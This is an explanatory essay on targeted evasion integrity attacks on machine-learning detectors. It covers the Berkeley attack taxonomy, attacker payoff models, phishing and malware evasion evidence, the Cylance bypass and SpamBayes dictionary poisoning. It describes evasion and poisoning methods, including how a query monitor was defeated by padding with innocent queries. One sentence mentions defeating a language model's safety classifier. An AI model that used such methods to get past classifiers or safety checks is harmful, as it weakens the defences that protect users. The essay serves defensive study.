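# Targeted evasion integrity attacks on classifiers: why attackers usually try to get only some malicious samples past a detector

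## What a targeted evasion integrity attack is

A detector is a program that classifies inputs as malicious or benign. Spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detection systems are detectors, and many of them learn from examples, which lets them catch malicious inputs that no expert has written a rule for. In a targeted evasion integrity attack, the attacker wants the detector to label particular malicious inputs benign, changes or selects them until it does, and does not care how it classifies everything else.

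The words "targeted", "evasion" and "integrity" correspond to the three axes of a scheme that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley proposed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and expanded in *The security of machine learning* (2010). Later authors kept much of the vocabulary but changed some of its meanings, especially that of "targeted".

### A detector and its two kinds of error

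SpamBayes, for example, is a statistical spam filter that the Berkeley group used in its experiments. It breaks an email into tokens, mostly words, and scores each token by estimating from past mail the probability that an email containing it is spam. It then combines the token scores into a message score, assuming for simplicity that they are independent. The filter compares the message score with two thresholds and files the email as spam, legitimate or "unsure" (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2011).

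For security purposes, Barreno and colleagues treat detection as a two-way decision despite the three labels, because the user sees messages labeled legitimate or unsure but never sees those labeled spam. A spammer therefore only needs the filter to label a message unsure.

Write s(x) for the score of an input x, and t for the threshold at which the filter blocks it. The classifier f is then

f(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

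Label 1 (positive) means malicious, and label 0 (negative) means benign. Each input x has a true label y, and the classifier errs when its output f(x) differs from y. A false positive is a benign input that the classifier labels malicious, and a false negative, or miss, is a malicious input that it labels benign.

Suppose the filter receives 10,000 emails, 4,000 of them spam, and flags 3,960 of the spam messages and 6 of the legitimate ones. Its detection rate (the share of malicious inputs that it flags) is 99%, which leaves 40 misses. Its false positive rate is 6 in 6,000, or 0.1%. Lowering the threshold t would catch some of the 40 but block more legitimate mail, and raising it would do the reverse. A threshold can remove both kinds of error only if every spam message scores higher than every legitimate one, and in real mail the scores overlap.

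Barreno and colleagues tie each of the two errors to a security goal. Misses violate the integrity goal, which is to keep attackers away from whatever the detector protects. False positives tend to violate the availability goal, which is to keep attackers from disturbing normal operation, because the detector itself then turns legitimate input away. A virus author wants misses, but an unscrupulous merchant may want false positives so that the detector blocks a competitor's customers as intruders. In data security, "integrity" usually means that nobody has tampered with the data, but an attacker can violate a detector's integrity goal without altering anything inside the detector.

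### Three axes and eight kinds of attack

The first axis, influence, describes what the attacker can manipulate. In a causative attack, the attacker manipulates the training data so that the resulting classifier makes errors later. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and manipulates its inputs at test time. These attacks are now commonly called poisoning and evasion, respectively (Biggio and Roli, *Wild Patterns*, 2017).

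The second axis is the type of security violation. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to make the detector miss malicious samples. An availability attack makes the detector unusable. The two Berkeley papers describe availability attacks slightly differently: in 2006 Barreno and colleagues had in mind a flood of both false positives and false negatives, while the 2010 paper describes denial of service, usually through false positives. Huang and colleagues later added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the detector, but these have little bearing on evasion.

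The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which aim at one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim at a broad class of inputs. Both Berkeley papers describe this axis as a continuous scale.

The three axes are independent, so two options on each give eight classes. The table illustrates them with spam examples from Barreno and colleagues, lightly reworded.

| | Integrity (misses) | Availability (mostly false positives) |
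|---|---|---|
| Evasion, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message until the filter passes it | Flood one chosen inbox with bounces and automatic replies |
| Evasion, indiscriminate | Try many spam messages and use any that pass | Flood any of several inboxes |
| Poisoning, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Mis-train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
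| Poisoning, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | Mis-train the filter to block legitimate mail broadly |

The targeted evasion integrity attack sits in the top left cell. The 2010 paper illustrates it with a "shifty spammer", who rewords a sales message, for instance by swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms, until the filter no longer detects it. In the paper's scenario, the spammer faces two practical limits. The spammer needs some way to find out whether the message arrived, and each round of disguise may make the advertisement worse at selling. This loss of sales is an example of a modification cost, which is whatever the attacker gives up, in effort or in the usefulness of the sample, by changing it.

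According to Huang and colleagues, the known real attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be evasion attacks on integrity. Senders either obscured the spam-like content or added innocent content to it. This is a judgement specialists made in 2011, not a count, so we don't know from it how many of those spammers cared about getting one particular message through.

The attacker in the third row of the table has the same goal but pursues it through the training data, which makes this a targeted poisoning integrity attack. Its methods have little in common with rewording a message, but to the defender the result looks similar, because the detector still works as usual except on a few inputs that the attacker chose.

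### Putting the goal into a cost function

Barreno and colleagues turn the scheme into a game. In the evasion version, the defender moves first and chooses a learning algorithm H. The attacker then chooses a procedure for producing test inputs. The algorithm learns a classifier f from the training data, and the attacker's procedure generates a test set E, using whatever the attacker knows about f and about the data behind it. At the end both sides add up the cost:

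total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over every pair (x, y) in E.

The function C takes an input, the classifier's label for it and its true label, and returns the cost to the defender as a number. A negative cost is a benefit to the defender. For simplicity, the authors assume that the defender's cost is a similar benefit to the attacker, but they note that their argument doesn't depend on this. In the poisoning version of the game, the attacker also chooses a procedure that affects the training data, but the cost formula stays the same.

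Unlike the loss functions that ordinary machine learning uses, C takes the input x as its first argument. A standard loss depends only on f(x) and y, so every miss counts the same. C can assign a greater loss to missing an email with ransomware attached, which may shut a company down, than to missing a chain letter, which is a nuisance.

Two of the three axes determine the shape of C. An integrity attack concentrates the defender's cost on misses, and an availability attack concentrates it on false positives. A targeted attack puts high cost on a small number of inputs, and an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many. In their simplest form the shapes look like this:

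- If all errors count equally, C(x, f(x), y) = 1 whenever f(x) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.
- For an integrity attack, C(x, 0, 1) is high and C(x, 1, 0) is zero. Only misses matter.
- For a targeted integrity attack, C(x, 0, 1) is high if x belongs to a target set T, and zero for every other input.

The filter with 40 misses and 6 false positives has a total cost of 46 if all errors count equally. If a seller of counterfeit watches disguises one of the 3,960 messages the filter caught and gets it through, the total rises to 47, a change that nobody would notice. But if the cost function's target set contains only the seller's message, the cost rises from zero to its maximum, because getting that message through was all the seller wanted.

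The target set T has to account for the attacker's freedom to rewrite the message. The seller wants to deliver an advertisement that still sells watches, so T has to include the original text and every version that would still do that, with lower values for heavier disguises. Only one version has to succeed, so even "this message must get through" leaves the attacker some choice. Barreno and colleagues face the same difficulty. In their poisoning scenario, a spammer with one fixed text counts as targeted, but a spammer with a polymorphic text, which has many interchangeable variants, counts as indiscriminate. The difference between targeted and indiscriminate is a matter of degree.

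### This message, or any message

Two attackers who each need a detector to miss only a few samples can still have different goals. One needs a fixed set of samples to get through, such as a certain contract offer that has to reach a certain buyer or a certain piece of malware that has to run. The other can use any sample that gets through. The 2006 paper draws this distinction for poisoning attacks, as the difference between "permit a specific intrusion" and "permit at least one intrusion". For evasion, the 2010 paper contrasts a spammer who has a particular message to deliver with one who modifies several campaigns to see which changes work.

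The authors file the second attacker under "indiscriminate", whose aim they paraphrase as "any false negative". The word suggests large-scale damage, and that is misleading. Let S be the collection of malicious inputs that an attacker could use. Then

- the attacker with a fixed target needs f(x) = 0 for a given x, or for each x in a small set T;
- the attacker with a free choice needs f(x) = 0 for at least one x in S;
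- broad failure means f(x) ≠ y for a large share of all inputs, including those that have nothing to do with the attacker.

Free choice, where getting any message through counts as success, is the weakest of these demands. An attacker who gets a particular message through has also met it, but the reverse does not hold. If a filter with a 99% detection rate missed each spam message independently with a probability of 1%, a spammer who sent 100 different messages would have about a 63% chance of at least one miss, and one who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance, while the detection rate stayed at 99%. These figures overstate the spammer's chances, since messages from one sender resemble each other and a filter that catches the first will probably catch the next. Barreno and colleagues also warn that a large number of trial messages can itself look anomalous.

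Getting a particular malicious sample past a classifier is harder than getting any one of many past it, and the success is less likely to last. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that targeted attacks depend on how the classifier labels one point or a few points, which makes them more sensitive to movements of the decision boundary, the border between the inputs that a classifier flags and those that it passes. If a spam filter retrains overnight and the boundary shifts a little, a spammer who can use any message picks another, while one who needs a specific message to get through may have to start over.

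Some authors use "indiscriminate" for a third, much more ambitious goal. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) says that an indiscriminate integrity attack may aim to maximise the fraction of malicious samples that the classifier gets wrong. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives a similar example, in which the attacker wants as many spam emails as possible to evade detection while changing their content as little as possible. Such an attacker is trying to lower the detection rate, and complete success would make the filter useless against spam, though legitimate mail would still arrive normally. Because "indiscriminate integrity attack" can mean either getting a single malicious sample past the classifier or making the detection rate collapse, one has to check the objective stated in each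 paper.

### Other meanings of "targeted"

In most recent work on adversarial examples, "targeted" has nothing to do with which input the attacker cares about. It refers to the wrong answer. The usage makes sense for image classifiers, which choose among many classes: an attacker may want a stop sign read as a speed limit sign, or may be content with any reading other than "stop sign". A survey called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) (the title is a popular one in this field) gives the usual mathematical form. In a targeted attack on an input x, the attacker looks for the smallest change η such that

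f_k(x + η) ≥ f_j(x + η) + κ for every class j other than k,

where f_j is the classifier's score for class j, k is the wrong class that the attacker has picked, and κ is a safety margin. In an untargeted attack the attacker only tries to make the classifier's loss on the true label as large as possible, with a cap on the size of η.

This distinction disappears for a spam filter. A malicious message can only be misclassified as "benign", so an attacker who wants any error wants that one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes a related point about malware, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about benign programs flagged as malicious. Under this definition, every attempt to evade a detector is targeted, even an attempt to get all spam past it.

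Biggio and Roli proposed separate terms for the two meanings of "targeted". Attack specificity, which ranges from targeted to indiscriminate, describes which samples the attacker wants misclassified. Error specificity, which is either specific or generic, describes which wrong class they should end up in. They explain in a footnote that they avoid the other naming convention because it invites confusion. Few later papers seem to have followed them. *Divided We Fall* (2025) mixes the two vocabularies, using "untargeted" and "indiscriminate" as synonyms. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) uses "targeted" for an attack with any predetermined outcome, such as extracting a particular individual's training data.

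The confusion affects how people read results. Suppose researchers modify 1,000 malicious files separately and get 800 of them past a detector. These are 1,000 targeted attacks as the Berkeley papers use the term, and the 80% success rate estimates the chance that an attacker with one such file could get it past the detector. The detector does not now miss 80% of all malware, because the files other people send have not changed.

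"Targeted" also has a meaning, older than machine learning, that concerns the victim. Security staff call an attack targeted when an intruder has picked out one company, person or machine. The original scheme includes this sense too. In the 2006 table, a targeted availability attack makes the system unusable "for one person or service", and the flooded inbox in the 2010 examples is the same type of target. Barreno and colleagues concede there that such a flood cannot be aimed at specific messages, since it hits the whole inbox. Biggio and Roli likewise describe targeting a specific set of samples as a way to reach a given user or protected service.

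However, an attacker can target a specific victim without needing a specific sample to get through, and the reverse is also possible. A spy who wants a foothold in one ministry may write twenty different emails and need only one to arrive. A mass marketer with a single sales text and ten million addresses needs that text to get through, but not to any particular recipient.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, published as AI 100-2 E2025. The taxonomy, one aim of which is a common vocabulary, uses "targeted" in two senses. In the chapter on evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the class that the adversarial example ends up in, and untargeted if any incorrect class will do. In the chapter on poisoning, a targeted attack changes the model's prediction on a small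 number of chosen samples. Only the poisoning definition matches Barreno's. The index has an entry for targeted poisoning but none for evasion with a fixed target set, which falls under the general entry for evasion, among the integrity violations.

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues also defines integrity more broadly than the Berkeley group did. An integrity violation is any interference that forces a system to perform poorly against its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. This includes false positives the attacker wants as well as misses on malicious inputs. For poisoning, the report links the second and third axes by noting that availability attacks typically degrade the model on all samples, while targeted attacks violate integrity on a few. It credits this classification to an earlier survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), where targeted poisoning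 causes errors only on specific samples and the system keeps working normally for legitimate users.

The link holds for most attacks in the literature, but it leaves out some of the eight classes. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) demonstrates a "focused" attack that keeps a victim from receiving one specific legitimate email. This is a targeted availability attack in the Berkeley scheme, but under NIST's definitions it looks like targeted poisoning, and hence an integrity violation, although no malicious message has got past the filter. The wording may still change, because NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems.

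## Why most attackers gain only from their own samples

Barreno and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the defender's loss is the attacker's gain. This is good enough for classifying attacks, but it obscures why an attacker would be content to get only a few samples past the detector. Attackers have expenses of their own, and they gain nothing from much of the harm that a failing detector does to its owner.

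### The attacker's payoff

Let the target set T be the malicious samples that the attacker owns. The attacker's payoff is

payoff = Σ v(x)·a(x) − M − Q − p·L, summed over every x in T.

Here v(x) is what sample x is worth to the attacker if it passes, and a(x) is 1 if it passes and 0 if the detector flags it. M is the total cost of modifying the samples. Q is the cost of queries, the trial inputs the attacker uses to learn what gets through. The last term is the expected loss from discovery, where p is the probability that the defender notices the attack and L is what the attacker then loses, which could range from a blocked account to a prison sentence.

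More queries raise both Q and p. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker who tests samples against a cloud security service pays for every query, and that many queries from one computer may arouse suspicion and lead the service to stop answering.

Research on attacks often leaves such costs out. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 27% did not mention costs. They argue that real attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost.

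An attacker earns nothing extra if the detector also starts to miss 5,000 malicious files that belong to other people. Those misses give the defender a reason to repair the detector, and the repair may well catch the attacker's samples too, although the flood of other malware could arguably give the attacker some cover.

In an invented example, a detector faces 10,000 malicious files, 40 of which belong to one attacker. Each of the 40 is worth 100 to the attacker if the detector misses it. Changing a file so that it passes costs 5, while breaking the detector so that it misses all 10,000 costs 2,000. These figures leave out queries and discovery for now.

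| | Change the 40 files | Break the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 40 | 10,000 |
| Income | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost | 200 | 2,000 |
| Net gain | 3,800 | 2,000 |

Breaking the detector causes 250 times as many misses but earns the attacker no more money. It would pay off only if the attacker earned more than 1,800 from other sources, or a little over 0.18 for each of the other 9,960 files. A seller of evasion tools might be able to charge that low price, but an attacker who only uses malware has no customers to charge.

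The conclusion holds even if the invented numbers change quite a lot. Changing the 40 files is still the better plan as long as more than 22 of them pass. The result is more sensitive to the attacker's share of all the malware. At 5 per file, changing 400 files costs as much as breaking the detector, so an attacker who owned more than 4% of the malware would do better to break it if there were no risk of discovery. Discovery makes breaking the detector less profitable. If the vendor notices the collapse and repairs the detector when the attacker with 40 files has collected only half the income, that attacker has spent 2,000 to earn 2,000.

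### Do the reasons hold up?

Attackers have five reasons, of unequal strength, to prefer the narrow attack: they have no interest in protecting rivals, disguising a few samples takes little effort, the damage is less visible, the defender responds more slowly, and few attackers can reach the training data.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone's malware but their own. Rosenberg and colleagues make a similar point about ransomware developers, who collect no ransom if an anti-malware product stops their program from running. Both claims are premises based on how the malware business works, but they are hard to dispute. An attacker might even prefer that the detector keep catching malware from competitors who target the same victims.

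The attacker also doesn't profit from harm to the detector's vendor. Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which ransomware gets past a detector and locks a customer's systems. If the customer pays, the attacker gains the ransom, while the vendor usually loses very little because its contract or insurance covers such failures. If the customer refuses, the attacker gains nothing, although the customer's systems are still compromised. The vendor may even earn money by helping with the recovery.

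An attacker who gains only from their own samples may still have many of them. Professional spammers on Facebook earn very little from a single post, since most people don't buy the fake sunglasses it advertises, so they have to post a lot, usually with automated tools. In terms of the formula, the attacker needs a large T when v(x) is small. A spammer could instead post rarely and carefully imitate an ordinary user, but each post would take more work and still earn little. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, expect such attacks to be rare for that reason. Careful work on a few samples makes more sense when each one is worth a lot, as with ransomware.

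A 2020 malware contest gives an idea of what it takes to disguise chosen samples. Attackers received 50 malicious programs and had to get them past a set of detectors while keeping the programs working. The winners got all 50 past every detector, mainly by embedding the malware in another program. One of those detectors had won the defence half of the contest and stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted.

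In the second contest, in 2021, teams had to change ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same. Four teams succeeded on all seventy combinations of page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, who used 320, were two people who made their last submission on day 42, while the team with 608 queries was a single person who finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their effort. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a query count is a poor measure of the time and expertise that an attack requires. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated the work and may have spent the least human effort of all.

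The cost per sample may also rise with the number of samples. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 Twitter exchange that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious features in common, not calculating an adversarial example. An attacker who wants to disguise only a few files doesn't need such a tool.

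Sometimes one discovery works for any number of files. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) discusses the antivirus product Cylance, which used a list of trusted content to avoid false positives. Researchers worked out what was on the list and added pieces of it to malicious files, which the product then labelled benign. After the first file, disguising a second takes almost no work, and anyone who learns the trick can use it. But the bypass doesn't help malware without the added content, so it falls well short of breaking the detector.

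Neither contest required entrants to break a detector for everyone, so this evidence doesn't measure how much effort that would take. It does show that disguising one's own samples often takes little effort, but the claim that this is easier than breaking the detector for everyone still rests on argument.

Barreno and colleagues note that users who detect a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, and that the risks can be even greater if they don't detect it. An attacker with samples to deliver should want the failure to go undetected, because users who abandon a detector may replace it with one the attacker has not yet learned to evade. Poisoning raises a similar concern, since Yang and colleagues argue that a backdoor that protects everyone's malware leaves a larger trace in the model.

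But an attack whose results attract little notice can still be detected while the attacker prepares it. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) measured how conspicuous the search for one adversarial image is. They ran 100 trials, each starting from an image the classifier labeled correctly. An attacker who could see only the model's outputs needed about 63 queries on average, or about 72 when the model had been trained to resist such attacks. Successive queries were nearly identical, which made the search detectable. A monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 detected the attacker in 76 of the 100 trials with the ordinary model and in 87 with the hardened one.

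Mixing in unrelated, innocent pictures helped the attacker only a little at first. Once there were enough of them to push the suspicious queries out of the monitor's memory, the attack succeeded almost every time, but it needed many more queries. The experiment used small photographs and a single user, so the exact figures won't carry over to a malware service with thousands of customers. It still shows that an attacker who wants the detector to miss only one sample may have a sizeable discovery term in the payoff.

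Facebook's defences make such a search even harder. Before any classifier evaluates the content of a post, one layer checks for automation, another checks whether the account or access token is legitimate, and a third checks for unusual activity. The automation layer is enough to block attackers who query the system repeatedly over a short period. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, blocked attackers typically cannot tell which layer blocked them and have to try many different changes.

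**Response time.** In the same Twitter exchange, Berlin bet that if someone deployed most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and force the attacker to rewrite the tool that generates the files. This is a vendor's bet on its own staff, not a measurement. Battista Biggio replied that it depends, because the changes in question are legitimate ones, such as adding sections to a file. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind, since companies worry about attacks at scale, while the attackers in research papers tend to be subtle. If they are right, a subtle attacker can expect more time before the defender reacts.

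The value of that time to the attacker depends on the sample. Spyware that reports home every day is more useful the longer it survives. Once ransomware has encrypted a company's files, a detector update two hours later changes little for that victim. A small attack can also end quickly, because one alert recipient may be enough to expose it. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The messages were available to study only because recipients had reported them.

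An attacker at test time controls only the inputs they submit. To make the detector miss other people's files, the attacker would have to change those files, the software or the training data. Changing the training data is called poisoning. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish attackers who have no access to the training set from those who can read it, add to it or modify it, and only attackers who can add to it or modify it can poison it. Raff and colleagues rate evasion by an attacker with partial or minimal knowledge of the model as realistic for the average company, and poisoning by the same attacker as unrealistic. They base these ratings on their own judgement, not on a count of attacks.

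Attackers' access to training data is less limited at antivirus companies, which retrain on files collected from the wild, including files that anyone can upload to public scanning services. An attacker can easily add a sample this way but can't easily choose its label. Poisoning also requires access to the training data whether the attacker wants to protect one file or ruin the whole detector, so limited access is mainly a reason to prefer evasion to poisoning. It makes broad failure of the detector less likely only because it leaves attackers with evasion, which works on their own inputs.

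The strongest of the five reasons is that attackers lack interest in rivals' samples, and this holds whatever the technology. The other four depend on the detector, the value of each sample and how many samples the attacker has.

### What attackers do in practice

The best field evidence comes from a commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. The detector compares screenshots of web pages with the brands they might be imitating and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those imitating the 40 most frequently copied domains, it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked these by eye for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after 4,600 pages. The other pages they checked were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a brand had a new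 logo.

The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages. They altered the styling of the company name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped the logo or other content on 20. The company name was missing from 16 pages and the logo from 13. Other pages had a stretched logo, a patterned background or a misspelling such as "Passwrd". The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one.

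The researchers looked for traces of gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker calculates how small changes to the input affect the model's output, then changes the input in the most useful direction. They found nothing that looked like one, but they admit they can't be certain, because proving how somebody made a page would practically require asking the attacker.

Every one of these tricks changes the attacker's own page. A blurred logo may help that page get past the detector, but it does nothing for the next phisher's page. The payoff model predicts this, but the sample could hardly have shown anything else, because the researchers looked at individual pages, where an attempt to poison the detector would not have been visible. They also started from pages that the detector was unsure about, so the study left out any phishing page that the detector confidently labelled benign, which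 is the best result for an attacker.

More recent reports fit the same pattern. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes phishing emails that researchers at the security company Barracuda identified. The senders inserted hidden, harmless text to get past the filters and used language models to mass-produce it. The hidden text helps only the emails that contain it, however many are sent. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, gives no information about who the senders were or whether they cared which emails arrived.

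*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to hide a network intrusion. On this view, practical attacks are simple changes made without querying the model or knowing anything about it. This describes attackers' methods but doesn't establish their goals, since an attacker could want to hide a single file or make the detector fail for everyone, with or without gradients.

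### What incident reports reveal about motive

There is surprisingly little evidence in collections of incidents, which should be a more direct source. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Many of the cases in MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, are attacks by researchers. Eykholt and colleagues discuss four cases. In the first, researchers found source code and credentials of the face recognition company Clearview AI on a badly configured server. In the second, researchers noticed that the email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in email headers, and used them to build a copy of the model. In the third, the security company Kaspersky tested its own malware detector. In the fourth,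 the only crime, two fraudsters in China used photographs of other people and a deepfake app to pass a face recognition check, then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company.

Raff and colleagues assembled eight cases, mostly from ATLAS, and asked whether a real attacker would have had a reason to carry out each one. For several, they doubted it. For example, a printed sticker on a hat may confuse a face recognition system, but anyone who sees it can tell that the wearer is trying to hide. Three of the eight cases are also among Eykholt's four, so there are nine different cases between them. The tax fraud is the only one of the nine in which criminals are known to have made money by evading a model, about $77 million according to Raff and colleagues.

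The fraudsters needed the system to accept their fake identities, and that was very likely their goal. A system that accepted every face would have let them in too, but it would have earned them nothing extra and might have led the tax office to switch it off. This is only one case, though, and the goal is inferred from what the fraud required, not from anything the fraudsters said.

For most incidents, researchers cannot thoroughly investigate the attackers' motives. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse et al. combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. They found that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and the application that such an investigation needs.

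Surveys can't show what attackers were after, because the respondents are defenders. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning, and poisoning was their main worry. Only 6 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models more robust. When another team interviewed practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general response was "Why do so?" These answers show that many companies were not looking for such attacks, and a company that isn't looking is unlikely to notice when one malicious file gets through.

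The record is also skewed because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to report. Many people have a chance to notice when a detector fails for everyone, but when it misses one invoice or one malicious program, the victim may never find out, or may find the damage without learning that a classifier had passed the file. Reported incidents should therefore overrepresent broad failures. Yet none of the nine cases involves criminals disabling a detector for everyone, which is mild evidence that such attacks are uncommon. The evidence is not stronger because researchers supplied most of the nine cases and companies have their own reasons to keep quiet about a broken detector. These collections cannot be used to estimate how often narrow attacks succeed.

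## Attackers who do want the classifier to fail broadly

Some attackers benefit from errors on other people's inputs. Sellers of evasion tools make money when their customers' malware gets past detectors, and saboteurs may want a spam filter to block legitimate mail. A spammer who sends millions of messages through one shared filter gains from almost any loosening of it, and someone who wants a language model's help with a long and dangerous project needs the model's safety classifier to fail many times.

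### Sellers of evasion tools

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on work on Google's abuse defences and reports that underground services for making malware "fully undetectable" had multiplied. Some let criminals test a file against all antivirus products. Others automatically repackage malicious documents and offer a warranty.

A seller's target set contains every customer's file, so it can be very large. But the seller doesn't want the detector to miss all malware, because owners whose files already get through have no reason to pay for the service, not even the 0.18 or so per file that made breaking the detector worthwhile in the invented example. The ideal product gets any customer's file past the detector without helping files the seller hasn't processed.

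The best documented method that could have become such a product is the 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus model, which used content that the software treated as safe. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* credits it to Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber, who had set out to find a "universal bypass". They published the method instead of selling it, and reported that it worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384 programs.

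BlackBerry, Cylance's owner, disputed the word "universal". It first confirmed a flaw that could be used to bypass "the anti-malware component of the product" (BlackBerry, 2019). On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, it wrote that the technique bypassed only one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Both sides may be right, since the researchers counted the files their method worked on and BlackBerry counted the components the method bypassed.

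The public bypass did not last long. Jonathan Spring, who wrote the entry on the flaw for the CERT vulnerability database, gives 21 July as the date of the patch, but BlackBerry said that day that it had fixed the scoring that runs in the cloud and that new software for customers' computers would follow within days. A seller would have kept the method secret, and the bypass might have worked for much longer, although every file sold would have given BlackBerry another chance to spot what the files had in common.

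Each buyer of an evasion tool is still a narrow attacker who wants certain files to get through, but the detector's vendor bears the losses from all the buyers together. If a method that works on 90% of files is for sale, the vendor faces something close to a broad failure, even if the measured detection rate on everyone else's malware doesn't change.

### Making a filter block legitimate mail

Other attackers want false positives. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that competes for a contract and wants to keep rival bids from reaching the customer. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who makes the filter block so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off and sees the spammer's advertisements. Of the two, only the spammer needs the filter to fail broadly, since the bidder needs it to block just a handful of messages and would rather nobody noticed anything else wrong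 with it.

The Berkeley group tested the spammer's plan on SpamBayes in what they call a dictionary attack. The attacker sends emails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. These emails really are spam, so the filter learns from them as spam, and the words in them become more suspicious. Leaving aside a small correction for rare words, SpamBayes gives a word w the score

P(w) = r_S / (r_S + r_H),

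where r_S is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain w, and r_H is the same share for legitimate messages.

Suppose the training data consist of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "agenda" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.001 / 0.011, or about 0.09, which marks it as a sign of legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain "agenda", r_S rises to 106 in 5,101, or about 0.021, and the score rises to about 0.68. The attack barely changes the score of a word that already appears in nearly every email, but most words are rare like "agenda", so an attacker who supplies 1% of the messages can change many scores.

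In the 2010 paper, the researchers trained the filter on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Attack emails made up 1% of the training data, or about ten messages. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail.

| Words in the attack emails | Labelled legitimate | Unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
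| 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (a simulated upper limit) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 attack emails in an inbox of 10,000 contain six to seven times as many tokens as all the original mail, so anyone who looked at message size would notice them.

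The poisoned filter also caught more spam, labelling 98% to 100% of it correctly, up from 80%. The attack therefore does not help the spammer until the user stops using the filter. Barreno and colleagues consider a 10% false positive rate enough to make a filter unusable, which is plausible, but they did not measure how users responded. Users might instead retrain the filter or switch to a better one.

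An attack that makes the classifier fail broadly is easy to catch. The researchers tried a defence that trains small filters with and without each new training message, and rejects the message if including it noticeably lowers accuracy. This rejected every dictionary attack email, and the filter again labelled 95% of legitimate mail correctly. But the defence made training about a hundred times slower and rejected around 3% of harmless training messages.

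The same defence did much worse against the bidder's focused attack, in which the attack emails contain only words that the attacker expects to appear in the one message they want blocked. It removed between 7% and 25% of those emails, depending on how many of the words the attacker had guessed. It missed the rest because an email that damages the filter only for one future message does little harm to the test messages that the defence uses. An attacker who knew every word could still get 66% of the target messages labelled spam and another 13% labelled unsure.

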